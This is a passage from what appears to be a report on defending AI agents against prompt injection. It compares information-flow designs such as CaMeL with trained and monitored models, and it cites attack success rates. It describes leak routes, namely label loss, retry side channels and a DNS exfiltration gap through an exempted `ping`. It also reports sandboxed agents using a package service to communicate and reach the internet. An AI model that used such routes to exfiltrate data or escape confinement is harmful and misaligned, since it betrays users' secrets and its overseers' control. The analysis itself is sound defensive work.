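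- The interpreter updated a variable's label only on the branch of the program that it actually ran. Suppose a plan sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so `rich` keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about a secret balance. The plan can then send an email only if `rich` is true.
- The code that retries a failed plan is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

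An outsider would struggle to exploit the last two, because CaMeL writes its plan before it reads anything an outsider controls. The lost label is more worrying, because an ordinary plan for writing a reply could easily insert a customer's words into a template.

The lost label is a coding defect if CaMeL's design requires labels to follow data, as every description of it suggests. But Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no formal definition apart from its Python code, so an analyst has little to compare the code with. They defined the rules for their own interpreter mathematically and used a computer to check a proof that the interpreter follows them. The proof rules out this type of leak, but it doesn't help if a developer labels a source wrongly or the plan endorses the wrong file.

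Commercial products have had similar problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown machines, but its developers mistakenly exempted `ping`. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, so an attacker who controlled the name server could receive a stolen key as part of that name.

Redesign therefore trades some architectural risk for implementation risk. This is usually worthwhile, because a missing entry or a lost label is easier to repair than an unsafe design. The trade is worse if the enforcing code is large or the agent is good at finding mistakes in it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents in separate sandboxes, with no outside attacker directing them, used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

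### The case for better models and monitoring

Some developers would rather improve the model, monitor it and restrict it less. The best evidence for this approach comes from Li and colleagues, who found that Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist injection, completed 55.0% of the open-ended tasks with no other defence. Attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for unprotected GPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence.

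In their benchmark, for example, a shopping agent has to follow a checkout page's instruction to log in and ignore an advertisement's instruction to send money. Both instructions are untrusted text, but they differ in meaning and in where they appear on the page. A model can consider these differences, while a rule based only on where the data came from tends to allow both or refuse both.

The OpenAI incident supports this side too. If capable agents search for gaps in whatever confines them, developers need models that don't search. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that the incident shows incomplete enforcement, because the package service could make internet requests that nobody had authorised. Developers can close that gap and verify the fix, but they can only test a sample of a model's behaviour. The paper admits, however, that such enforcement is difficult to build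 around large, general-purpose services, so its argument depends on work that developers have yet to do.

The 9.0% figure warrants the same caution as other results from fixed attacks. Li and colleagues used a standard attack and describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past Meta SecAlign.

Monitoring has drawbacks too. In Li and colleagues' tests, two detectors that screened incoming text stopped almost every attack, but they also removed so many helpful instructions that GPT-4o completed 0% of tasks with one and 10% with the other. A third detector left the agent useful when there was no attack, but 27.2% of attacks succeeded. Monitoring the agent's proposed actions instead of incoming text may work better. Claude Code now combines a model that assesses actions with fixed permission rules and an optional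 sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts such combinations as long as the model's assessment cannot override the fixed rules.

A company can rely more on monitoring when it can undo what the agent did. If a shopping agent follows a malicious instruction and orders the wrong item, an alarm an hour later is soon enough, because the customer can return the item. But if an agent emails a sales team's discount list to a competitor, the team can't take it back once the competitor has read it, so the company has to check the email before the agent sends it.
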